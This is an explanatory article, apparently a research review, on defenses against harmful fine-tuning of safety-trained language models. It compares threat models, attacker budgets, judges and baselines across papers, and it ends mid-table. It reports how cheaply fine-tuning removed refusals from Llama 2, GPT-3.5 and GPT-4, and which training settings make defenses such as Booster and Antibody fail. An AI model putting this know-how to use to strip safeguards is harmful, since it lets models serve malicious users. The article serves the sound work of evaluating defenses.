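# Do Papers on Defenses Against Harmful Fine-Tuning Share Threat Models and Baselines?

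## What harmful fine-tuning is and how a defense is tested

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that makes a safety-trained language model comply with harmful requests, whether or not the person who does the training intends it. Companies such as OpenAI and Meta train their chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for malware. Anyone who can train such a model further can also change that behavior, and in late 2023 several research groups showed that this takes little effort. Researchers have since proposed many defenses. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists almost forty, and its list is selective. A company choosing among these defenses must rely mainly on the experiments in the papers that propose them, so it matters whether those experiments measure the same thing.

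A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. In the safety training that follows, the developer has the model imitate good answers (instruction tuning) and usually also rewards it for answers that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). The resulting model answers most questions and declines the harmful ones.

Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on a smaller dataset, which a user might want in order to make the model better at summarizing dialogues or solving school mathematics. Each example pairs a prompt $u$ with the answer $a$ that the model should give. Training looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the model's weights $\theta$ (the numbers that determine its behavior) that makes those answers as probable as possible:

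$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \; \sum_{i} -\log p(a_i \mid u_i;\, \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

This formula does not depend on whether an answer is harmful. If the dataset pairs harmful prompts with compliant answers, fine-tuning makes compliance more probable, and it changes the same weights that the safety training adjusted.

Many of the papers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) explain in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that a layer of the model multiplies its input $x$ by a large matrix $W$. LoRA keeps $W$ fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, so the layer computes $h = Wx + BAx$, and training changes only $A$ and $B$. Since $B$ starts at zero, the model behaves as before until training begins.

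### The discovery in 2023

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained eight open chat models from five organizations on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, which took no more than an hour of GPU time. They tested the models on 200 questions from categories left out of the training data. The models gave violating answers to between 0% and 25.5% of the questions before the training, and to between 98% and 99.5% afterwards. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for which Meta had used some 100,000 safety examples, went from 0% to 99.5%, while its average over six benchmarks of general ability fell only from 55.8 to 55.1.

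Within a day of that paper, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported similar results in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* for a model whose weights they could not access. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service cost less than $0.20 and raised the share of test prompts that got a maximally harmful answer from 1.8% to 88.8%. One pass over Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset with nothing harmful in it, also raised the share, from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. A customer could therefore make a model less safe without intending to or noticing.

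Benign data does not always do this. Huang and colleagues found that training on SST2, a dataset of movie reviews labeled by sentiment, hardly changed how often Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers. But their experiment differs from the Alpaca experiment in the data, the training method and the judge, so the reason for the different result is unclear.

Larger and stronger models were no safer. With one GPU and a budget under $200, Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat so that it refused only 5 of 520 harmful instructions. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned GPT-4 on 340 examples, again through OpenAI's service. The original model gave useful answers to 4 of their 59 prohibited test prompts, and the fine-tuned model to 56.

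### Who controls the training, and when a defense can act

These experiments took place in two quite different settings. In a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads data, and the provider trains the model on its own machines, keeps the weights, and hosts the finished model. Zhan and colleagues could change only one training setting, the number of epochs, or passes through the data. The provider can also inspect the uploaded data. After Zhan and colleagues disclosed their results, OpenAI began to filter some harmful prompts, though the researchers' own training examples still got through.

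Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model such as Llama 2 and train them. The attacker picks the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the number of steps and the algorithm. After release, the developer has no control over these choices and, as Lermen and colleagues point out, cannot take the model back.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) defines success against such an attacker in terms of the attacker's training budget. Let $f(t)$ be the model's harmfulness after $t$ steps of harmful training, and $\phi$ the most harmfulness that the defender will accept. A defense has strong resistance if $f(t) \le \phi$ for every $t$. It has weak resistance if $f(t)$ stays below $\phi$ for some number of steps, and the defender then tries to make that number so large that the attack exceeds the attacker's budget. The paper assumes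 this budget is too small to train a comparable model from scratch, since an attacker who could do that would not need to attack this one.

Researchers disagree about which of the two settings is worth working on. The setting also limits when a defense can act, which is how researchers classify defenses.

An alignment-stage defense changes the safety training, before users fine-tune the model. Vaccine, for example, disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training in the direction that most weakens its refusals, and trains it to refuse anyway. This is meant to help the model withstand similar disturbances from later fine-tuning. A fine-tuning-stage defense works during the user's training. Lisa, for example, alternates between training on the user's data and on a set of safety examples, and penalizes large changes to the weights.

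A post-fine-tuning-stage defense repairs the model after it has been fine-tuned. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) compares the weights of a safety-trained model with those of the same model without safety training to work out which directions of weight change are compatible with safety. It then projects the user's LoRA update onto those directions. In one test, fine-tuning on a wholly harmful dataset raised a model's average harmfulness to 4.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the projection reduced it to slightly below its level before fine-tuning.

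Of the three stages, the developer of an open-weight model can apply defenses only at the alignment stage, because it takes no part in the later ones. It can also filter the pretraining data, which a few researchers have tried. A fine-tuning service can apply defenses at all three stages and combine them. It runs an alignment-stage defense once but has to run the others again for every customer.

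### One test from start to finish

Most tests follow the same outline and measure two outcomes. The harmful score is the share of answers to harmful test prompts that a judge, usually another model, marks as harmful, so a lower score is safer. Fine-tuning accuracy is how well the model does the task the user trained it for. The harmful-data ratio $p$ describes the attack. It is the fraction of the user's data that is harmful, so $p = 0$ means that all the data is benign.

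For example, suppose the user's dataset has 1,000 examples and $p = 0.1$, so 100 examples are harmful and 900 are benign. After fine-tuning, the testers give the model 1,000 harmful prompts, and the judge flags 420 of the answers. The harmful score is then 42%.

For a real case, take Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, who propose a defense that combines the alignment and fine-tuning stages. Their standard test goes like this:

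1. They start from Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, in the version without safety training.
2. They carry out the safety training themselves, with the defense built in. For this they use harmful prompts with refusals, and also a set of harmful prompts with compliant answers, which the defender may study in advance.
3. They build the user's dataset: 1,000 examples at $p = 0.2$, so 800 school mathematics problems from a dataset called GSM8K and 200 harmful examples. The harmful examples are not the ones that the defender studied, but both sets derive from the same collection, BeaverTails.
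4. They fine-tune with LoRA for 20 epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$.
5. They put 699 harmful prompts to the result, let a moderation model flag the answers, and test the model on 1,000 mathematics problems.

They then repeat the procedure for the baselines, which are the earlier defenses they compare with their own, and for an undefended reference model that gets ordinary safety training and fine-tuning. Besides Vaccine and Lisa, the baselines include Booster, an alignment-stage defense that simulates a step of harmful training and limits how much the model learns from it. The results are averages over three runs.

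| Method | Harmful score (%) | Fine-tuning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 23.94 | 10.90 |
| Vaccine | 23.60 | 11.70 |
| Lisa | 5.86 | 9.23 |
| Booster | 9.06 | 16.27 |
| Antibody | 1.24 | 15.07 |

Each defense's score should be compared with the undefended model's. Booster's 9.06 is a large improvement on the undefended 23.94, but it would be a failure if the undefended model had scored 5. The table also includes accuracy because a defense that simply stopped the weights from changing would keep the model safe but prevent it from learning anything.

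Even so, the two numbers cover only part of what a defense should do. Rosati and colleagues set out four conditions. Resistance is what the harmful score measures. Trainability, the ability to learn a harmless task about as fast as an undefended model would, is roughly what fine-tuning accuracy measures. Stability means that the defense leaves the model's general abilities intact before anyone fine-tunes it, and generalization means that the defense holds against harmful data that the defender has not seen. The test above checks generalization only in a mild form, with new examples from a familiar collection, and it does not check stability at all. (The vocabulary is not settled either. Huang and colleagues use "stability" for performance on the user's task, which Rosati and colleagues would call trainability.)

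### Why two papers are hard to compare

Every such test depends on at least six choices. The researchers choose an attacker, either a service's customer or someone who has the weights, and set the attacker's budget of examples, steps or computing time. They choose the harmful and benign data and the ratio between them. They choose a model that already has its developer's safety training, or do that training themselves. They also choose a judge and the baselines. If one paper reports a harmful score of 5 for its defense and another reports 15 for a different defense, any of these choices could explain the gap.

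In the results of Nguyen and colleagues, which of two baselines is safer depends on the test setup. In the standard test, Lisa is safer than Booster, with a harmful score of 5.86 against 9.06. Booster becomes safer if SST2 replaces the mathematics problems, with a score of 14.31 against Lisa's 22.94. The same happens if the only change is from Llama-2-7B to Qwen-2-7B (2.19 against 3.91), or if the only change is lowering $p$ from 0.2 to 0.1 (2.91 against 3.82), though this last gap amounts to only about six answers out of 699. These results all come from one research group using the same judge and test prompts, whereas several choices usually change together between papers.

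Training settings also affect how much safety is lost. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples per step) generally did more damage to safety, even with benign data. For models that handle both images and text, *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) found that LoRA consistently produced less safe models than training all the weights on the same data.

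Huang and colleagues say they chose a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ partly because a rate that low keeps the harmful score from rising much while the model still learns the user's task. That is reasonable for a service, where the provider sets the rate and would prefer a low one, but an attacker with open weights has no reason to keep it low. Antibody, which Nguyen and colleagues also test at $10^{-5}$ by default, begins to fail noticeably at ten times that rate, and Booster begins to fail at a lower rate than Antibody does.

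Judges can also score the same answers differently. Zhan and colleagues counted partially harmful answers as successful attacks, while Qi and colleagues included only answers with the worst possible rating in their harmfulness rate.

Huang and colleagues decline to say which type of defense works best against which type of attack because, they note, some papers test only with harmful data, others test only with benign data, and even papers that test the same type of attack use different datasets.

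Several kinds of evidence help show how far the published papers share these choices, and what a practitioner can conclude where they do not. The most direct is what the papers state about their attackers, data, scores and baselines. Comparing a single defense's scores across papers shows how the differences affect results. Repeated experiments and stronger attacks test whether the original results hold up, and shared benchmarks test many defenses with the same procedure. The practice of model developers shows which of the assumed attackers and defenders resemble real ones.

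## What the papers assume about attackers and defenders

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and what the defender controls. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey of attacks and defenses, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that studies differ widely on these points and that the differences determine whether two methods are comparable. In work on harmful fine-tuning, the largest difference is who fine-tunes the model after the developer's safety training.

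### Two settings and the powers in each

In the service setting, the attacker is a customer who can attack only through the dataset. Nguyen and colleagues assume the provider has full control over the fine-tuning, as do Huang and colleagues in their survey. Because the customer can choose any harmful-data ratio $p$, Huang and colleagues want a defense to work at every ratio.

In the open-weight setting, the attacker controls everything that happens after release. *Representation Noising* (2024) proposes a defense, RepNoise, and assumes that the defender has no control over the model once the attacker has its weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defense called TAR against an attacker who has unrestricted access to the weights but limited computing power. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark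 that runs the same attacks on many models, also lets the attacker alter the model's internal representations while it runs.

The table below builds on the overview of who controls each stage in Huang and colleagues' survey. They mark the attacker and the defender as each having only partial control over fine-tuning in a service. The table splits fine-tuning into data, settings and weights, following the other papers.

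| Power | Service: customer | Service: provider | Open weights: attacker | Open weights: developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out the safety training | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Choose the fine-tuning data | Yes | Can filter it or add to it | Yes | No |
| Choose the training settings and algorithm | Hardly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read and edit the weights | No | Yes | Yes | Only before release |
| Deploy the finished model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
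| Control how the model is used | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The last row is debatable. Huang and colleagues assume the provider has no control over this stage, yet they list a defense called PTST, in which the provider adds a safety prompt whenever the fine-tuned model answers.

These powers affect what data an attacker would use. A provider can screen uploads, so a customer has a reason to hide a few harmful examples among many benign ones. Someone with the weights doesn't need to hide harmful data, so Hossain and colleagues take several attacks that earlier researchers designed for concealment and run them on wholly harmful data.

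Some tests of service defenses, including the standard Antibody test, leave out the screening. Huang and colleagues measured one moderation model that missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly removed 3.64% of harmless ones. At those rates, screening would reduce the 200 harmful and 800 benign examples in the Antibody test to about 15 and 771, lowering the harmful share $p$ from 20% to about 2%. The remaining 15 or so harmful examples might still be enough to do damage. Qi and colleagues undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, though they did not mix them with benign data.

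### What the attacker wants

Huang and colleagues describe two kinds of customer. One collects harmful data by accident and cannot filter it out, so the provider has to keep the model safe to maintain the quality of its service. The other uploads harmful data to frame the provider, asks the fine-tuned model harmful questions, and points out that the answers came from the provider's servers. Huang and colleagues think accidents are more common but consider framing the more serious threat, because legal trouble could shut the service down permanently. Nguyen and colleagues, who work in the same setting, worry instead that someone will exploit the compromised model for malicious purposes.

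Malicious use is also the usual concern in the open-weight papers. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al.) assumes an attacker who wants to use a model for harmful or illegal purposes, such as phishing, that its safety training would otherwise prevent.

The attacker's goal differs even among these papers. Tamirisa and colleagues test refusal, as most of the literature does, but they also test a safeguard that removes hazardous knowledge from the model, which the attacker tries to restore. They measure that knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, which a well-protected model should get wrong.

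Hossain and colleagues test only refusals, but they count an attack as successful only if the model keeps most of its general ability. In their experiments, this means losing no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. When they dropped this limit, some attacked models looked very harmful by the judge's score but had lost much of the ability that would make them useful to a criminal. Tamirisa and colleagues define the attacker's goal as the lowest possible safety score within a compute limit, with no condition on general ability. An attack that made a model harmful but severely reduced its general ability would therefore count as a success only under Tamirisa and colleagues' definition.

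### The attacker's budget and the immunization conditions

Rosati and colleagues assume an attacker who has plenty of harmful data but a limited budget of $T$ training steps, and who can keep the model from whichever step works best. Even weak resistance requires a defense to outlast that budget. Their framework covers both open weights and fine-tuning services. With open weights, the attacker pays for computing and can also change the model's architecture or the training objective. With a service, the attacker pays the provider's price for training, for example by the token.

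The defender chooses $\phi$, the maximum harmfulness it will accept. Rosati and colleagues suggest setting it to the harmfulness of the undefended safety-trained model before any attack. They also mention a looser limit, under which the defended model only has to be less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack. They do not think meeting the looser limit should count as a defense, though they accept it as an early research goal on difficult datasets. Many comparisons in this literature, including the Antibody results above, are between defended and undefended models after an attack. These comparisons can show that a defense helps without showing that it meets the stricter limit.

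Besides resistance, the immunization conditions are stability, generalization and trainability. Rosati and colleagues define stability and trainability with a measure $g$ of the model's ability on harmless tasks. For stability, the defended model $M^*$ has to match the original model $M$ before anyone fine-tunes it, so that $g(M^*, D_{\text{ref}}) \approx g(M, D_{\text{ref}})$ on some reference dataset $D_{\text{ref}}$, and $M^*$ should not be easier to manipulate through prompts than $M$. For trainability, if the two models reach similar performance on a harmless task after $t_1$ and $t_2$ steps, then $|t_1 - t_2| \le \epsilon$ for some small $\epsilon$. Generalization requires a defense built with one set of harmful examples to resist an attack that uses none of those examples.

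Trainability is optional in this framework, because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still safe from harmful fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues include it because fine-tuning is so useful that people with harmless aims would otherwise want to remove the defense. A fine-tuning service cannot treat trainability as optional, since its customers pay for fine-tuning. An attacker with open weights can do everything a customer can and more, so a defense that stops that attacker should also stop a malicious customer. But a service could not use a defense that works by making the model hard to train.

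The budgets are hard to compare. Tamirisa and colleagues give 500 training steps as an example of a reasonable limit and claim resistance to attacks of hundreds of steps. They also assume that the attacker will not spend a significant fraction of what it cost to train the model. An attacker could run far more than hundreds of steps and still satisfy that assumption, but the claimed resistance would not cover the attack. Steps are also an ambiguous unit because the number of examples per step can vary. An attack of 500 steps processes 4,000 examples at 8 per step, but 32,000 at 64 per step.

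### Average case and worst case

Suppose researchers try 26 attacks on a defended model. The harmful score is 5% after 25 of them and 90% after the other one. The average is about 8%, which makes the defense look safer than it is against an attacker who has the weights. That attacker can try all 26 attacks and keep the model that scores 90%, so the worst case is what counts.

An average over typical datasets is more useful when nobody is looking for the weakest point. If customers sometimes upload harmful data by accident, the average gives the provider a fair estimate of how often the fine-tuned model is unsafe, but it would be a poor guide to the risk from a customer who is trying to frame the provider.

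Tamirisa and colleagues assume an adversary but report averages over up to 26 attacks. They call a safeguard tamper-resistant if safety stays high across a broad range of strong attacks. Hossain and colleagues report both the highest harmfulness from any attack and the average over the malicious attacks. They keep the average because it indicates how much searching an attacker might need to do, which takes effort even if the search eventually succeeds.

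A worst case also covers only the attacks that researchers include. Rosati and colleagues leave out reinforcement learning and direct editing of the weights, and Tamirisa and colleagues leave out attacks through prompts. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that this focus on fine-tuning is too narrow for open-weight models, because people who host a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources and without changing any weights. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) argues that the threat model for open-weight models is so broad that it is difficult even to evaluate whether a safeguard lasts, and that flawed evaluations may give policymakers a false sense of security.

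The attacker's knowledge also matters. Li and colleagues distinguish knowledge of the user's task and data, of the training settings, and of the defense. The threat model in the Antibody paper specifies the customer's data but not whether the customer knows which defense the provider uses. That knowledge can determine whether a defense works. In BackdoorAlign, a defense for fine-tuning services, the provider trains the model to associate a secret string of random tokens with safe answers, then adds the string to every prompt. This needs only 11 safety examples, but the provider must keep control of the string, so the defense can't be used for open-weight models.

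### Harmful data, benign data or both

Huang and colleagues also recorded what kind of fine-tuning data each defense paper used in its tests. Of the 31 defenses in their table, 11 were tested only with harmful data, 10 only with benign data and 10 with both.

The split partly follows the type of defense. Only one of the eight alignment-stage defenses was tested only on benign data, compared with seven of the sixteen fine-tuning-stage defenses. This makes some sense because RepNoise and TAR are for models that an attacker will deliberately corrupt, whereas many fine-tuning-stage defenses are meant to protect ordinary customers from an unwanted side effect of training. But a provider choosing between a defense from each group would have no common test for comparing them.

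Defenses with the same label can also differ in how they were tested. Among the defenses that faced only harmful data, Constrain-SFT was tested on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, while SAFT was tested on harmful and benign data mixed in various proportions. Vaccine was also tested on mixtures, but it counts as having faced both kinds because its tests included $p = 0$. Four of the ten defenses that faced both kinds (Vaccine, Lisa, Booster and Antidote) come from Huang's own line of work, so fewer research groups test both than the number of defenses suggests. The table also includes a defense for image generators and another that was tested on image classification.

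Huang and colleagues compiled the table to look for patterns in which defenses work better against which attacks. Such patterns are difficult to find from the published results alone, because for about two-thirds of the defenses the original paper omits one of the two basic cases, and good results on one do not imply good results on the other. For instance, a method that detects harmful examples may have nothing to detect in a benign dataset that still weakens the model's refusals.

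### Is the open-weight setting worth defending?

Huang and colleagues doubt it, and give two reasons in a Q&A appended to their survey. They first ask why people would attack a model they run themselves, and suggest that it might happen by accident if some of the training data is harmful. They argue that the original developer is then not clearly responsible for what the model produces, because the user both trained and deployed it.

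Their other reason is that defense seems very hard. Someone who controls the training can take larger training steps. In an extreme case, a user could take an unsafe model from elsewhere and claim to have made it from the developer's release, which no defense could prevent.

The argument about motive does not cover the attacker in the open-weight papers, who wants to use the model to hurt other people. It works only if the defender's sole concern is liability, and even then it is open to dispute. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that developers have a duty under tort law to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and may be liable if malicious actors can easily adapt their models to cause it. Elsewhere in their appendix, Huang and colleagues assign the publisher of an open model partial liability because it did not filter harmful material out of the training data. Their extreme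 case has a similar limit, since a lie about where a model came from might embarrass the developer but would not help anyone write malware.

The argument about difficulty is stronger. Rosati and colleagues in effect answer that a defense need not be unbreakable if it makes the attack require too many resources. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider the problem intractable, but offer TAR as evidence that progress is possible.

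Hossain and colleagues do not address these two objections directly, but they start from the opposite position. Only alignment-stage defenses can apply once the weights are public, and a service can use them too, so they regard these defenses as the most broadly applicable kind and the open-weight problem as especially pressing. But a defense that can apply to open weights may still not work, and in the same paper the alignment-stage defenses mostly fail against well-tuned attacks. On present evidence, Huang and colleagues may well be right about the difficulty, although they are wrong about the motive.

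According to Huang and colleagues, the disagreement has also affected which papers get published. In an earlier version of the survey, they complained of their "miserable submission experience" and wrote that conferences had rejected some papers because reviewers lacked common knowledge about the attack, though they conceded that other rejections were justified. They offered their questions and answers for authors to cite when reviewers questioned the setting, and they asked reviewers not to reject a paper mainly for its setting, since most methods extend easily to a fine-tuning service.

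This account suggests that authors and reviewers had not agreed on which attacker a defense paper should assume. It does not show that the reviewers were wrong, because it gives only one side and readers cannot check the reviews. The claim about extending methods is reasonable for alignment-stage defenses that leave the model easy to train. It does not hold in the other direction, because a defense that needs control over training cannot protect open weights.

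### The harmful data that the defender holds

The papers also differ in the resources they assume the defender has. Huang and colleagues list three kinds of data: harmful questions with refusals, harmful questions with compliant answers, and ordinary questions with ordinary answers. Vaccine needs only the refusals, while Booster and Antibody also need the compliant answers. TAR uses harmful data, plus ordinary data to help preserve the model's general abilities. Safe LoRA instead needs the weights of the same model with and without safety training.

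Even the smallest of these requirements has been contentious. In the earlier version of their survey, Huang and colleagues warned that reviewers might reject a paper for assuming that the defender has a set of refusals, although they thought safety training was almost impossible without one.

The assumption that the defender has compliant answers matters more, because those answers show the defender what the attack data looks like. Huang and colleagues insist that the defender's examples must differ from the attacker's, since a defense would be meaningless if the defender already knew the attack data. Rosati and colleagues make the same assumption, as do Nguyen and colleagues. But two sets with no examples in common can still be very similar, as in the Antibody test, where both come from BeaverTails.

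Rosati and colleagues distinguish two levels of generalization. In-domain generalization means the defender and the attacker use different examples of the same kind of harm, such as toxic text. Cross-domain generalization means they use different kinds of harm, as when the defender prepares with toxic text and the attacker trains on answers to harmful questions. They also propose an intermediate test, in which the defender never sees one category of the BeaverTails dataset, such as animal abuse, and the attacker uses only that category.

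Most of the evidence covers the easier case, in which the attacker's data is similar to the defender's. *Representation Noising* (RepNoise) claims to mitigate only these in-distribution attacks. Li and colleagues report that even a small shift in the data can make RepNoise nearly ineffective. They also note that researchers have tested Vaccine, Booster and related defenses mainly on in-distribution data, and that systematic tests on other data are lacking. Tamirisa and colleagues went further by including attackers with datasets held out of the defense.

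An attacker could train a model on a kind of harm that the defender did not prepare for and might still make it comply with harmful requests more generally. When Yang and colleagues trained models on 100 harmful examples, the models then complied with harmful requests in categories that the training data had left out.

How much the defender has to foresee depends on the setting. A provider sees each customer's data before training on it and can update its own collection of harmful examples as new kinds appear. The developer of an open-weight model has to choose its harmful examples before release, and the defense has to work against whatever data people use for as long as copies of the model exist.

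## The attacker built into each defense's training objective

A developer finishes an alignment-stage defense before any attack begins, so they have to train the model against a substitute for the attack. This substitute is part of the training objective, the quantity that the safety training minimizes, and it can differ even between defenses with the same stated threat model. Vaccine, Booster and a 2025 defense called CTRAP are all designed for a fine-tuning service whose customers may upload harmful data. Vaccine's objective represents the attack as a small disturbance of the model's internal activations, while the other two represent it as a single training step on harmful data.

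The objectives are easier to compare in one notation. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights. A loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the target answers in a dataset, so a low loss means that the model readily produces those answers. Three losses matter here:

- $L_s(\theta)$, the safety loss, on harmful prompts with refusals
- $L_h(\theta)$, the harmful loss, on harmful prompts with compliant answers
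- $L_c(\theta)$, the capability loss, on ordinary prompts with ordinary answers

The gradient $\nabla L_h(\theta)$ is the direction of weight change in which the harmful loss rises fastest. Each step of harmful fine-tuning moves the weights in the opposite direction, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L_h(\theta_t)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In the formulas below, the developer chooses $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ to set how much each term counts.

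### Bounded disturbances and noise

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, began with a measurement. They fine-tuned a safety-trained model and compared its activations, the outputs of its layers, on the safety examples before and after. The activations drifted further when the fine-tuning data contained more harmful examples. Vaccine therefore represents the attack as a drift $\epsilon = (\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_L)$, with one component added to the output of each of the model's $L$ layers:

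$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \; L_s(\theta, \epsilon)$$

Here $L_s(\theta, \epsilon)$ is the safety loss with the drift added, and $\rho$ limits the drift's total size across all layers. The inner maximization finds the drift that most damages the refusals, and the outer minimization trains the model to refuse despite it. Each training step takes two passes through the model. The first computes the gradient of the safety loss with respect to each layer's output and rescales it to length $\rho$ to get the drift, and the second updates the weights with that drift added. A variant, *Targeted Vaccine* (2024), saves memory by adding drift to only some of the layers.

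Vaccine uses no harmful answers, so the attacker's strength enters the objective only through $\rho$, the limit on the drift it trains against. The drift from a real attack could exceed $\rho$. When Huang and colleagues raised $\rho$ from 0.01 to 10, the harmful score after an attack fell from 54.4% to 44.2%, but fine-tuning accuracy also fell, from 94.4% to 89.0%.

RepNoise does use harmful answers, but it does not simulate an attack. Its objective in *Representation Noising* has three terms:

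$$\min_\theta \; L_c(\theta) \;-\; \beta L_h(\theta) \;+\; \alpha\, D\big(Z_h(\theta), \mathcal{N}\big)$$

The first term preserves performance on harmless examples, and the second raises the harmful loss. In the third, $Z_h(\theta)$ is the distribution of the model's activations on harmful text, $\mathcal{N}$ is random Gaussian noise, and $D$ measures how far apart the two are. The derivation uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence for $D$, but the implementation uses maximum mean discrepancy, which needs only samples from each distribution. If the activations were pure noise, they would carry no information about the harmful text, and an attacker would have little to exploit.

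The noise term seems to account for most of the reduction in harmfulness. After one attack with 1,000 harmful examples, the undefended model had an average harmfulness of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model trained with only the first two terms scored 0.64, and the full RepNoise model scored 0.10.

The paper also proves that the best starting weights against harmful fine-tuning are those whose activations hold the least information about the input. But the proof relies on a simplified model of training that, among other things, ignores randomness. In the experiments, a defense built on harmful questions and answers did not protect against attacks with toxic text.

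### Simulated attack steps

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, put a piece of the attack itself into the objective:

$$\min_\theta \; L_s(\theta) + \lambda \left[ L_h(\theta) - L_h\!\left(\theta - s\,\frac{\nabla L_h(\theta)}{\|\nabla L_h(\theta)\|}\right) \right]$$

The expression in the inner parentheses is the model after one step of harmful training, with the step rescaled to length $s$. The bracket is how much that step lowers the harmful loss. For small $s$ it is approximately $s\,\|\nabla L_h(\theta)\|$, so Booster penalizes the slope of the harmful loss rather than its level. In the experiments, a Booster model began fine-tuning with a fairly low harmful loss, which then fell slowly.

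The harmful score after an attack was 8.3% at $s = 0.1$ but 72.4% at $s = 0.5$, far worse than the 31.8% with no simulated step, so a larger $s$ does not simply represent a stronger attacker. Huang and colleagues suggest that such a large step makes training unstable and no longer resembles real fine-tuning.

CTRAP simulates almost the same step but has a different aim. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, found that RepNoise slowed harmful learning only at first. After about 400 steps, the harmful loss was close to that of an undefended model. They concluded that removing harmful knowledge is not enough while the model can still learn quickly, and that harmful training should instead destroy its general ability. Their objective is

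$$\min_\theta \; L_s(\theta) + L_c(\theta) + \lambda\, C\big(\theta - s\,\nabla L_h(\theta)\big), \qquad C(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p(e \mid x, y_{<t};\, \theta)\right]$$

The average in $C$ runs over ordinary conversations with prompt $x$ and answer $y$, which is $|y|$ tokens (words or pieces of words) long. $C$ is low if the model predicts one fixed token $e$, the word "error", whatever came before. The first two terms keep the released model useful, while the third trains it to collapse if someone takes a harmful step. (In describing their results, Yi and colleagues say that $C$ rises when the trap activates. That contradicts the objective, in which a low $C$ means collapse.)

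TAR, the defense of Tamirisa and colleagues, simulates longer attacks:

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim A}\big[R(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $a$ is an attack drawn from a set $A$, $a(\theta)$ denotes the weights after that attack, and $R$ is a penalty on the attacked model. Each simulated attack lasts up to 64 fine-tuning steps. $L_{\text{retain}}$ combines the loss on ordinary text with a penalty for changing the model's activations on that text.

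To restrict hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues choose an $R$ that maximizes the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, which means spreading probability evenly over all possible next tokens. This keeps the harmful loss high throughout the simulated attack. Using the negative of the harmful loss as $R$ worked badly, because the harmful loss exploded in the first few simulated steps but remained low at later ones. For refusals, $R$ is low if the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

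Tamirisa and colleagues trained models with simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps and then attacked each model for 1,000 steps. The longer the simulated attack, the longer the loss on hazardous text stayed high. Longer simulations also slow training, and even Booster's single simulated step roughly triples the time needed for safety training.

### Making harmful training damage the model

Two other defenses aim for the same result as CTRAP without simulating a step. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) introduces SEAM, which trains the gradients of the harmful loss and the capability loss to point in opposite directions, so that a training step that lowers the harmful loss raises the capability loss. SEAM also raises the harmful loss directly to increase the damage. The paper considers several adaptive attacks but leaves for future work an attacker who optimizes for a harmful task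 while preserving the model's capabilities.

*SDD* (2025) relies on the choice of training data. The developer trains the model to respond to harmful prompts with high-quality but unrelated answers. A request for malware, for example, might get a good soup recipe. An attacker who fine-tunes the model to answer harmful questions properly has to undo this training, and the paper reports that the model's general ability declines markedly in the process.

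### Fifteen defenses in four templates

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) classify fifteen defenses, including all of those above, by how they try to keep an attacker from getting a model that is both harmful and capable. Twelve use what they call anchoring, which tries to stop the model from becoming harmful. CTRAP, SEAM and SDD use self-destruction, which lets harmful training proceed but tries to make the model useless.

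They also sort the defenses into four templates by the form of the objective. In the table, $L_a = L_s + L_c$ is ordinary safety training, $\Delta$ is a set of allowed disturbances $\delta$, and $\theta'$ is the weights after a simulated attack.

| Template | Objective | Attacker it represents | Attackers it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | $\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_a(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_c(\theta)$ | One whose training changes the model by no more than a fixed amount | Those who train until the model has moved further |
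| Information removal | $L_a(\theta) - \beta L_h(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta)$ | One who needs the information that the developer removed | Those with different harmful data, or enough training to rebuild the information |
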